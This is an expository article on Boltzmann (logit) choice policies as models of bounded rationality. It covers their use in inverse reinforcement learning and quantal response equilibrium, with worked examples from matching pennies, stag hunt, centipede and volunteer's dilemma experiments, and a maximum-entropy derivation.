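# Boltzmann policies as models of bounded rationality among several agents

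## What a Boltzmann policy is and what changes when other agents choose too

A Boltzmann policy is a rule for choosing among actions at random, with better actions more likely than worse ones. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the Boltzmann distribution has the same form. Economists usually call the rule logit choice, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax or noisily rational choice.

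The rule models bounded rationality, which is decision-making under limits on information, time or computing ability. Experimental economists use it to describe how people play games in a laboratory. Machine learning researchers more often use it to infer what a person wanted from what they did, assuming that the person chose by a Boltzmann policy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it the most common model of approximately rational choice in machine learning and AI alignment, but argue that the field should look for alternatives.

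### The formula

An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a program. Its actions are the things it can choose. A reward, which economists call payoff or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Outcomes often depend on chance, so the relevant quantity for a choice is the expected reward, the average of the rewards of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, assigns a probability to each action.

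Write r(a) for the expected reward of action a. A Boltzmann policy then chooses a with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, r(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\lambda\, r(b))}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number λ, which is zero or positive, is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the rewards drop out and every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the probability piles up on the best action, or divides equally among the best actions if several tie. For any finite λ, though, every action keeps some positive probability, so a Boltzmann policy approaches perfect choice without ever reaching it (unless all the actions are equally good).

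The symbol and name for λ vary across the literature. Many machine-learning papers write β, and economists tend to call it precision. Skalse and Abate (2024) call it a temperature in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but in physics temperature is the inverse, so a hotter system is more disordered.

A Boltzmann policy picks each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its reward, not to the reward itself. Choosing in proportion to the reward is an older rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed for experiments on how people compare lights and sounds. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two drawbacks of using Luce's rule for payoffs. It fails when a reward is negative, because a probability cannot be negative. Adding a constant large enough to make every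 reward positive fixes this but changes all the choice probabilities. Using an exponential avoids both problems.

### Rewards of 3, 2 and 0

Take an agent with three actions, worth 3, 2 and 0. At λ = 1 the exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The same calculation at other values of λ gives:

| λ | Action worth 3 | Action worth 2 | Action worth 0 | Average reward earned |
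|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 2.95 |

At λ = 3 the agent still takes the second-best action about one time in twenty, but the worst action only about once in 8,500 choices, so it makes small mistakes far more often than large ones.

Adding 10 to every reward makes the actions worth 13, 12 and 10. This multiplies each exponential by the same factor, exp(10λ), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the probabilities don't change. Under the ratio rule, they would change from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to roughly 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. Goeree and colleagues count this against the ratio rule because adding a constant to all the payoffs of a game has no strategic consequences, so it should not change the predicted play.

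Doubling the rewards changes behaviour in the same way as doubling λ. Rewards of 6, 4 and 0 at λ = 1 give the λ = 2 row of the table, because λ and the rewards enter the formula only as a product. A λ of 1 when rewards are measured in dollars is therefore equivalent to a λ of 0.01 when they are measured in cents, so we can't judge how rational somebody is from λ without knowing the units of reward. An observer who sees only choices also can't tell whether an agent is choosing carefully or cares a great deal about the rewards. This is harmless for some purposes. Someone who assumes half the true λ will infer rewards that are twice as large as the true ones, but will still rank the actions correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a wrong λ also preserves the ranking of policies in sequential problems.

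The odds between two actions are exp(λ × the difference in their rewards) to one, so for a given λ they depend only on that difference. At λ = 1, the odds between the actions worth 3 and 2 are about 2.72 to one. If the action worth 0 is removed, those odds stay the same and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It makes the model easy to work with, but it is also a claim about people that could be false.

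### Why one mistake matters so much

The case for allowing noise is easiest to see in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Early IRL methods assumed that the observed person, often an expert demonstrating a task, chose optimally. Skalse and Abate say this assumption is often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and cognitive resources.

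Suppose that an expert's three actions have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and that in ten choices she takes the best action nine times and the second-best once. An observer compares hypotheses about her rewards by their likelihood, the probability of her choices under each hypothesis. Under strict best response, where an agent only takes actions with the highest expected reward, the true hypothesis gives each of the nine best choices probability one and the second-best choice probability zero. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, so it is zero, and the observer must reject the true hypothesis however well the expert chooses later. The hypotheses that survive are those on which the first two actions tie for best, including the useless one on which every action has zero reward.

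A Boltzmann model with λ = 1 can account for the same ten choices. Under the true rewards, the sequence has a probability of about 0.011. It is almost 3,000 times less likely if the first two rewards are swapped, and about 15 times less likely if the first two actions are both worth 3. The slip is weak evidence against the true rewards, and the nine good choices outweigh it.

The same arithmetic causes problems when fitting a model to experimental data. The textbook chapter *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* explains that a single decision that contradicts a deterministic model makes the likelihood zero at every value of the parameters, so the parameters cannot be estimated. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a "soft optimality" model, in which every action may occur, for the same reason. The approach remains the default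 where demonstrators are imperfect. The standard baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) is a model in which all the demonstrators share one reward and each follows a Boltzmann policy with its own λ.

This argument shows only that a model should give every action some probability, and many models do. One example is an agent who takes the best action 95 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. Such an agent is as likely to make an error that loses 3 units of reward as one that loses 1, which seems a poor description of most people. Other models also relate the probability of an error to the reward it loses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention random-utility models, in which people maximise rewards that random disturbances have shifted, and many of these do not yield the exponential formula. The Boltzmann policy therefore needs some further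 justification.

### Choices that unfold over time

Most behaviour that interests researchers is a sequence of choices, each of which affects the next. They usually describe it as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In this setting, a policy gives the probability of each action in every state.

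A good first move may bring no immediate reward, so the formula now uses the Q-value instead of the immediate reward. The Q-value is the expected total reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes the resulting model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference.

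Papers differ on which policy they use to compute the Q-values. Skalse and Abate use the optimal policy, so their agent may choose a suboptimal action now but values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards. *Human irrationality* instead includes the agent's later noise in the values, replacing the maximum over future actions with an average weighted by Boltzmann probabilities.

A small example shows how the two differ. An agent can take 1.9 now, or move on to a second choice between 2 and 0, with λ = 1 and no discounting. If the agent assumes it will choose perfectly later, moving on is worth 2, and it moves on with probability 0.52. If it allows for its own noise, it expects to take the 2 only 88 percent of the time, so moving on is worth 1.76 and the probability falls to 0.47. The two agents favour different actions, though both follow what the literature calls a Boltzmann policy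 with the same λ. The gap is small here, but it could be larger in a long task, which contains many later choices.

### A second agent

In that example, the agent's best choice depended on the errors it might make later. When other agents are present, its best choice also depends on their errors, and they act for reasons of their own.

The general setting is a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) defines it as a game in which the agents' joint actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent has its own reward, which may depend on what everybody does. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected discounted total reward. A Markov game with one state and one round is an ordinary one-shot game.

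The classical prediction for such games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players may randomise, but only among actions that are equally good. As Yu and colleagues put it, the concept assumes that agents never take suboptimal actions, so the zero-likelihood problem returns. It is worst when a player has a strictly dominated action, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly dominated, so it has probability zero in the equilibrium of a one-shot game.

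To see what a Boltzmann policy does instead, take a game that *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* works through. One player, Row, chooses Up or Down. The other, Column, chooses Left or Right at the same time. Row wants the pairs Up-Left and Down-Right, and Column wants the other two:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Row 4, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 1 |
| Down | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 0 |

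Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected reward is 4q from Up and 1 − q from Down, a difference of 5q − 1. Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, a difference of 1 − 2p. With two actions the Boltzmann formula needs only the difference, so if both players have the same λ,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\lambda(5q - 1))}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\lambda(1 - 2p))}$$

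Neither equation can be solved alone, because each player's policy depends on the other's. For a single agent, the formula turned rewards into probabilities in one step. Here it gives two simultaneous equations, and a prediction is a pair (p, q) that satisfies both. Games with more players and actions have more equations. In a Markov game, the equations also cover every state, because the value of a move depends on how everyone will play afterwards.

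At λ = 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.72 and q ≈ 0.39, while the Nash equilibrium is p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. Row's higher probability of playing Up is at least partly a sound response to Column's noise. In the Nash equilibrium Up and Down are worth the same to Row, but when Column plays Left 39 percent of the time, Up is worth 1.56 and Down only 0.61, so Row is right to lean towards Up. Row's behaviour then affects what Column should do. Goeree and colleagues note that noise which merely spreads out the choices in a simple decision can, through this feedback, shift the whole pattern of play in a game.

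λ also becomes harder to interpret. For a lone agent, a higher λ always makes the best action more likely, unless all actions are equally good. In this game, p is 0.5 at λ = 0, rises to about 0.72 at λ = 1, falls to about 0.68 at λ = 3, and returns towards 0.5 as λ grows without limit. Someone who saw Row play Up 60 percent of the time could not tell from that alone whether the players were very noisy or nearly perfect.

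Solving the equations is also harder than applying the formula. One method is to guess q, compute p from it, recompute q from p, and repeat. This converges to the solution at λ = 1, but at λ = 3, starting from an even split, p ends up jumping back and forth between about 0.09 and almost 1. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* instead recommends starting at λ = 0, where uniform play is always a solution, and following the solution as λ increases in small steps.

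Some games have several solutions. In a stag hunt, two hunters each receive 4 if both go after the stag. A hunter who goes after it alone receives nothing, and one who goes after a hare receives 3 whatever the other does. At λ = 1 the equations have one solution, in which each hunter goes after the stag about 6 percent of the time. At λ = 4 they have three, in which that figure is close to 0, 87 and 97 percent. Rewards and λ always determine a single agent's Boltzmann policy, but at λ = 4 they do not determine the hunters' policies, so the model needs another principle to choose among the three solutions.

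Researchers disagree about why people would choose by this formula. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) assume that players respond noisily to expected payoffs and expect everybody else to do so too, which yields simultaneous equations like those above. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead derives the formula as the model that adds the fewest assumptions beyond the person doing well enough. A third line of work assumes that agents must spend effort to work out which action is best, while Yu and colleagues model agents as taking turns responding to one another's current actions until the pattern of play becomes stable. Others reject all of these accounts because they think human errors are systematic and so can't be reproduced by independent noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers an alternative model for this reason,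 and Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviews attempts to handle both noise and bias among several agents. The evidence is also disputed. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) argue that the equilibrium model in its general form can fit any behaviour, which would make its good fit to experiments weak evidence for it. Goeree and colleagues reply that the standard assumptions about errors restore its empirical content. Researchers also disagree about how far rewards can be recovered from imperfect experts when the model of their imperfection is wrong. The presence of other agents could strengthen or weaken the case for the formula, because it gives people a reason to expect and allow for mistakes but also requires them to solve, or at least behave as if they had solved, equations that are harder than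 the choice they faced alone.

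## The view that players misjudge payoffs and allow for each other's errors

In McKelvey and Palfrey's account, people always pick the action that looks best to them, but they misjudge what the actions are worth. They are less likely to mistake a worse action for a better one when the difference in payoff is large, so they rarely make big mistakes. Each player also knows that the others misjudge their payoffs, and allows for this.

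Suppose action a has expected payoff r(a). The player perceives r(a) + ε(a)/λ, where ε(a) is a random error, and takes the action with the highest perceived payoff. The errors for different actions are independent and come from the same distribution. A higher λ makes them smaller, so a player with a high λ sees payoffs almost exactly as they are.

Goeree and colleagues write that the noise in players' choices may come from bounded rationality or from variables that the researcher cannot observe, and that economists more often have the second in mind. In the second case the player makes no mistake. Her mood or tastes that day change what an action is worth to her, and the researcher cannot see the change. Both explanations lead to the same formula, so the researcher cannot tell from choices alone which is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to infer a person's goals, because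 an odd choice is a mistake if the first explanation is right but evidence of what she wanted if the second is.

The second reading goes back to John Harsanyi, who argued in 1973 that small private variations in payoffs can explain why players seem to randomise. His variations shrink to zero in the limit. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) stresses that the random elements in McKelvey and Palfrey's theory do not vanish, so they keep affecting play.

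### How random errors produce the exponential

The Boltzmann formula follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians also use to model the largest value in a big sample. A Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

Suppose that the error on action a happens to equal x. Action a then looks better than action b if the error on b is below x + λ(r(a) − r(b)). The probability of this is exp(−exp(−x) × exp(−λ(r(a) − r(b)))). Since the errors are independent, the probability that a looks better than every alternative is the product of such terms, one for each alternative. It remains to average over the possible values of x, whose density is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)). This gives

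$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} \exp(-S e^{-x})\, dx, \qquad S = \sum_{b} \exp(-\lambda (r(a) - r(b)))$$

where the sum includes a itself, which contributes 1. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the integral into that of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λ r(a)) then gives the Boltzmann formula.

In this derivation, λ determines the size of the player's errors. A standard Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the player misjudges each action's payoff with a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ, whether the action is worth a cent or a thousand dollars.

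However, the idea that players misjudge payoffs doesn't imply that their errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed errors are at least as natural, and they give a different rule, which economists call probit. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, a player with λ = 1 picks the worse one 27 percent of the time under Gumbel errors and 29 percent under normal errors with the same spread. For a difference of 5, the figures are 0.7 and 0.3 percent, and the ratio between them keeps growing as the payoff difference increases. McKelvey and Palfrey's view is therefore a reason to expect people to choose better actions more often, but a much weaker reason to expect them to follow the exponential rule in particular.

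### Strategies that reproduce themselves

McKelvey and Palfrey define a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a set of strategies that form a fixed point. If we compute every action's expected payoff from these strategies and apply the noisy choice rule to those payoffs, we get the same strategies back. Logit QRE uses the Boltzmann formula as the choice rule, as in the two equations for Row and Column in the previous section. The definition makes the strong assumption that each player knows the others' true probabilities, errors included.

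Such strategies exist in every game, and the reason is easiest to see in a symmetric game with two players and two actions. Let p be the probability that the other player takes the first action. The noisy choice rule then gives a player's own probability of taking it, which we can plot against p. The curve is above 0 at p = 0 and below 1 at p = 1, because a Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability. It has no jumps, so it must cross the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. Goeree and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to any number of dimensions. The theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself, as the noisy choice rule does with the set of all possible strategies.

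The argument allows for more than one crossing, as in the stag hunt of the previous section.

### What happens as the errors shrink

As λ grows without limit, QRE can only approach Nash equilibria. If one action stays worse than another by some amount d, the odds of a player choosing it over the better one are exp(−λd) to one, which fall towards zero. Any action that keeps some probability in the limit must therefore be a best response to the other players' limiting behaviour, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

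For the logit version, McKelvey and Palfrey also found a way to choose among Nash equilibria. In generic games, the path of solutions that starts from uniform play at λ = 0 leads to a single Nash equilibrium. (A generic game is one without special coincidences in its payoffs, of the kind that a tiny change would remove.)

In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag half the time gets 2 on average from the stag and 3 from a hare. He therefore hunts the hare more often, which makes the stag even less attractive to the other hunter, so the path leads to the equilibrium where both hunt hares. The two solutions with a high probability of stag hunting lie on a separate curve, which exists only for λ above roughly 3.6. This curve joins the equilibrium where both always hunt the stag to a third equilibrium, where each hunts it with probability 3/4. Bland and Turocy (2024), in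 *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that every curve other than the one from uniform play joins two Nash equilibria in this way. The path selects the equilibrium that players can reach from nearly random play, even though each hunter would earn 4 instead of 3 at the stag equilibrium.

The result is restricted to generic games because a coincidence in the payoffs can make the path split. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Uniform play then solves the equations at every λ. At λ = 2 the path splits into three branches, one continuing with uniform play and the others leading to both drivers keeping left or both keeping right. Because the game is symmetric, the theory gives no reason to favour left over right. A slight advantage for one side would remove the split.

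### Ochs's matching pennies experiment

The game between Row and Column in the previous section, with its Nash equilibrium of 0.5 for Up and 0.2 for Left, comes from an experiment that the economist Jack Ochs reported in 1995. McKelvey and Palfrey divided the 52 periods of play into four blocks and fitted λ separately to each, choosing the value that made the observed choices most likely. Bland and Turocy reproduced their results:

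| Periods | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.383 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 | infinite |

These values of λ are not comparable with those in the previous section, because McKelvey and Palfrey first converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents, at a different exchange rate for each player. The largest prize for either player is then about 1.11 cents. A λ of 1.85 corresponds to misjudging each payoff with a standard deviation of 0.69 cents, which is large relative to that prize.

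QRE fits best in the third block, where both predictions are within half a percentage point of the observed frequencies, while Nash equilibrium misses by about 10 points for each player. QRE also explains why Column plays Left much more than 20 percent of the time in the first two blocks. It fits less well for Row in the first block, where Row played Up 52.7 percent of the time, which is closer to the Nash prediction of 50 percent than to the fitted 61.6 percent. QRE could not have fitted the data worse than Nash equilibrium, because it has a free parameter in each block and includes the Nash equilibrium as a limiting case.

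The last block is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Row played Up less than half the time, which no QRE of this game allows at any λ. If Row played Up less than half the time, Column would do better with Left and so would play it more than half the time. But Up is Row's better action whenever Column plays Left more than 20 percent of the time, so Row would play Up more than half the time, a contradiction. The fitting procedure therefore picks the closest available solution, which is the Nash equilibrium, where λ is infinite. This does not mean that the players had learned to choose perfectly, as an infinite λ normally would. Column was still playing Left 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the Nash equilibrium.

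The problem is clearer with a second way of estimating λ, which Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed in 2005 because it avoids solving the equilibrium equations. It computes what each action would have earned against the other side's observed play, treats those payoffs as fixed, and fits the Boltzmann formula to each player's choices. With this method, Bland and Turocy get 3.34 for the third block, nearly the same as before, and zero for the last, which means uniform play. Against the frequencies in the last block, Up was the better action for Row and Left for Column, yet both players chose their better action less than half the time. The two methods therefore place the same four periods at opposite ends of the rationality scale.

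Some of this could be chance, since the last block is a quarter as long as the others and λ is hard to estimate from few observations. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) simulates 100 sets of 50 plays of this game by players whose λ is exactly 1.5. The estimates obtained by solving the equilibrium equations average 1.50 but range from 0 to 5.17.

### Why Row's own payoff matters

Although the fit is uneven, QRE correctly allows Row's own payoffs to affect how often Row plays Up, which Nash equilibrium rules out in this game. In a Nash equilibrium, Row's probability of playing Up must make Column indifferent between Left and Right, since otherwise Column would not randomise, and that probability depends only on Column's payoffs. If Row's payoff for Up-Left rises, Row's probability stays the same and Column plays Left just enough less often to keep Row indifferent.

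In a QRE, Row needs a reason to lean towards Up, and a larger prize supplies one. With the original payoffs and λ = 1, changing only the prize for Up-Left has the following effect:

| Prize for Up-Left | Up, Nash | Up, QRE | Left, Nash | Left, QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Column still responds to a larger prize by playing Left less often, which removes part of Row's gain from Up but can't remove all of it. If Up and Down were equally good for Row, Row would go back to playing them equally often, and Column would have no reason to avoid Left.

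Experiments support QRE's prediction of the direction of the effect. Goeree and colleagues describe a similar game in which the row player's best outcome pays 10 and the other outcomes pay 1 or 2. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Right 90 percent of the time. In the laboratory, Row played Top significantly more than half the time and Column played Right significantly less than 90 percent of the time. QRE with a single λ, estimated from this game and one with a smaller prize, predicts deviations in the same directions but doesn't match the frequencies exactly.

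### Learning from experience

McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they gained experience, which would make λ rise over time. In Ochs's data, λ mostly rises, but it falls between the first and second blocks. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, accepts their reasoning for a stable environment but points out that a game may not provide one. Suppose that everyone repeatedly makes Boltzmann responses to the others' latest strategies. At a low λ, play settles down, and players can use their experience to judge payoffs better. In some games, a higher λ makes players overreact to each other, so play no longer settles and past payoffs become a poor guide to future ones. Compte proposes that λ rises only until play is about to become unstable.

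Under this rule, λ stops at about 2.5 in Ochs's game when payoffs are measured in cents. Row then plays Up 62 percent of the time and Column plays Left 34 percent of the time, not far from what Ochs observed in the third block. On this view, more practice would not have brought the players to the Nash equilibrium. Compte's rule also implies that λ differs between games, whereas experimenters often fit a single value to all of them.

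### Games with successive moves

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), McKelvey and Palfrey extend the theory to games in which players move one after another. They treat each decision point as if a separate agent made the decision, with a fresh set of errors, and call the result agent quantal response equilibrium. A player who moves twice expects her own later choice to be noisy, just like her opponent's. When everyone can see all the earlier moves, we can find the equilibrium by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

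The centipede game shows what this changes. Two players take turns, and at each turn the player either takes the larger of two sums of money, which ends the game, or passes. Passing doubles both sums but gives the other player the chance to take the larger one. In the four-move version, the payoffs in dollars are:

| Game ends when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
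| Player 2 takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At the last move, player 2 does better to take $3.20 than to pass and get $1.60. Player 1 can foresee this, so player 1 should take $1.60 at the third move rather than end up with $0.80. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so player 1 should take $0.40 at once. Every Nash equilibrium of the game has player 1 do this. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment, player 1 did it only 7 percent of the time.

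If both players have λ = 1.70, the value that fits these data best, player 2 takes at the last move with probability 0.94, because taking is worth 1.60 more than passing. The 6 percent chance that player 2 passes by mistake and player 1 gets 6.40 raises the value of passing at the third move from 0.80 to about 1.15. Taking still pays more, but only by 0.45, so player 1 takes with probability 0.68. One move earlier, player 2 can take 0.80 or pass. Player 1 will pass at the third move about a third of the time, which will probably bring player 2 the 3.20, so passing is worth 1.25 on average. Player 2 therefore passes more often than not. At the first move, passing is worth 1.06 to player 1, compared with 0.40 for taking.

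A small chance of error at the end thus makes passing the better choice at the start. On this account, even a selfish player who expects others to make mistakes should pass early. McKelvey and Palfrey argue that the model can explain behaviour previously attributed to altruism.

They also ran a six-move version, in which the largest possible payoff is $25.60. For each move, the table gives the share of players who took when they reached it, along with two sets of fitted probabilities. The Boltzmann probabilities come from *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015). The others come from Goeree and colleagues, who used a power version of the ratio rule, in which an action's probability is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ.

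| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, observed | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.75 | | |
| Boltzmann, λ = 1.70 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.94 | | |
| Power rule, λ = 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 | | |
| Six moves, observed | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Boltzmann, λ = 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Power rule, λ = 1.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

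The Boltzmann model captures the general pattern, in which most players pass early and take late. It does far better than a model in which players either follow the Nash equilibrium or choose at random, because that model fits best when every move is a coin toss. But the Boltzmann model is badly wrong about the start of the longer game, where it predicts that about 66 of the 281 first movers would take the money and only 2 did. The fitted λ has to be low to allow for the mistakes people made when several dollars were at stake. A player with that λ misjudges payoffs by around two dollars, and so should often take the first 40 cents by mistake.

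The Boltzmann formula seems to fit badly at both ends of the game for the same reason. Goeree and colleagues note that because payoffs double at every move, the formula predicts much more precise behaviour in the later moves, whereas a quarter of the players who reached the last move of the short game still passed. The power rule avoids this problem because doubling all the payoffs leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it predicts too little taking in the middle of the game. Even so, it fits the observed choices about as well as the Boltzmann formula in the short game (a log-likelihood of about −426, compared with −425) and much better in the long one (about −495, compared with −534). It also uses one λ for both games, while the Boltzmann model needs two. The centipede data therefore support the idea that players allow for each other's errors more than they support the exponential form.

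Altruism may also explain some of the passing. A player at the last move has no opponent's errors to allow for and loses money by passing. Yet 14 of 57 players passed there in the short game, giving up $1.60 so that the other player would get $6.40 instead of 80 cents. The Boltzmann model predicts that only three or four would do so, and misjudgement by selfish players seems a poor explanation for the rest.

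The model also assumes that errors are independent from one choice to the next and that everyone has the same λ. Westveld and Hoff (2010) let the size of the errors in the centipede game change as players gained experience. This improved the fit, but outcomes of games that shared a player were still correlated, which suggests lasting differences between people. Rampal and Stragliotto (2023), in *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium*, let players differ in λ and be uncertain about each other's values of λ.

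Because the model treats each decision separately, its prediction also depends on how a game divides choices into moves. Suppose a player has three equally good actions, a, b and c. In a single choice, she takes each with probability 1/3. If she first decides whether to take a, and then chooses between b and c, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Standard game theory often treats these two descriptions as the same game. McKelvey and Palfrey consider the difference an advantage of their model, because it matches some experiments in which people played differently when only the description changed.

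### Large groups

Errors can still matter when there are many players, because they do not always average out. The volunteer's dilemma is an example. Everyone in a group gets 0.8 if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people volunteer so much less in larger groups that the chance of having no volunteer rises from 12.5 percent with 3 players to 22 percent with 12. Goeree and colleagues report an experiment in which larger groups were instead less likely to end up without a volunteer.

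QRE predicts this. Volunteering costs at most 0.2 in a group of any size, so a fixed λ keeps each player's probability of volunteering above some minimum. Goeree and colleagues put that minimum at about 0.1 for the λ they estimated, which implies a λ of roughly 11. At that value, the chance that nobody volunteers falls from 12.5 percent with 3 players to about 7 percent with 12, because one small error is enough to produce a volunteer and a larger group has more players who might make one.

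For very large populations, solving an equation for every player is impractical. Mean field games replace the individual opponents with the distribution of behaviour in the whole population, which no single agent can noticeably affect. Suppose that commuters choose between a congested route, worth 1.3 − p to each when a share p of them use it, and an uncongested one worth 0.5. In the Nash equilibrium, 80 percent take the congested route, which makes the two equally good. If commuters follow a Boltzmann policy with λ = 5, the share must satisfy p = 1/(1 + exp(−5(0.8 − p))), which gives about 66 percent. Each commuter's choice is random, but the share is practically certain because the random part of the errors averages out. The errors still lower the share using the congested route from 80 to about 66 percent.

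*Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) develops QRE for games of this kind that unfold over time, where each agent has only a noisy estimate of its true objective. It also limits how far ahead the agents plan, a separate form of bounded rationality, and gives algorithms for finding the resulting equilibria. It compares these with entropy-regularised equilibria, in which agents randomise because the objective itself rewards them for spreading out their choices.

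## The view that the Boltzmann policy assumes the least

McKelvey and Palfrey derive the exponential form from the Gumbel distribution. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, object that choice theorists have never justified this distribution from first principles and assume it only because it makes the calculation work. They instead derive the Boltzmann formula as an observer's best guess about a player's choices when the observer knows only how well the player does on average. They don't claim to describe how the player thinks.

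The derivation relies on the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes used in 1957 to derive much of statistical physics. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is, and is highest when all options are equally likely. Jaynes advised picking the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know, because any other choice would build in information we don't have.

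### From an average reward to the formula

Suppose the observer knows the reward r(a) of every action and knows that the agent's expected reward is R. Many policies have that average. To find the one with the greatest entropy, we attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, writing λ for the constraint on reward and μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

$$L = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\Big(\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) - R\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_a p(a) - 1\Big)$$

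Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives −log p(a) − 1 + λr(a) + μ = 0, so p(a) = exp(μ − 1) × exp(λr(a)). The first factor is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a Boltzmann policy whose rationality parameter, λ, is the multiplier on the reward constraint. Since entropy is strictly concave, no other policy that meets the constraints has entropy as high.

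Take the agent with actions worth 3, 2 and 0, and suppose that the observer knows only that she earns 2.635 on average. Here are three of the policies that would produce this average:

| Policy | Worth 3 | Worth 2 | Worth 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the worst action | 0.635 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Boltzmann, λ = 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.714 |
| Never takes the second-best action | 0.878 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.370 |

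In McKelvey and Palfrey's account, λ sets the size of the player's errors. Here it is the rate at which the maximum possible entropy falls as the required average reward rises. λ is 0 when the required average is 1.67, which is what random choice would earn. It is negative below 1.67 and grows without limit as the average approaches 3.

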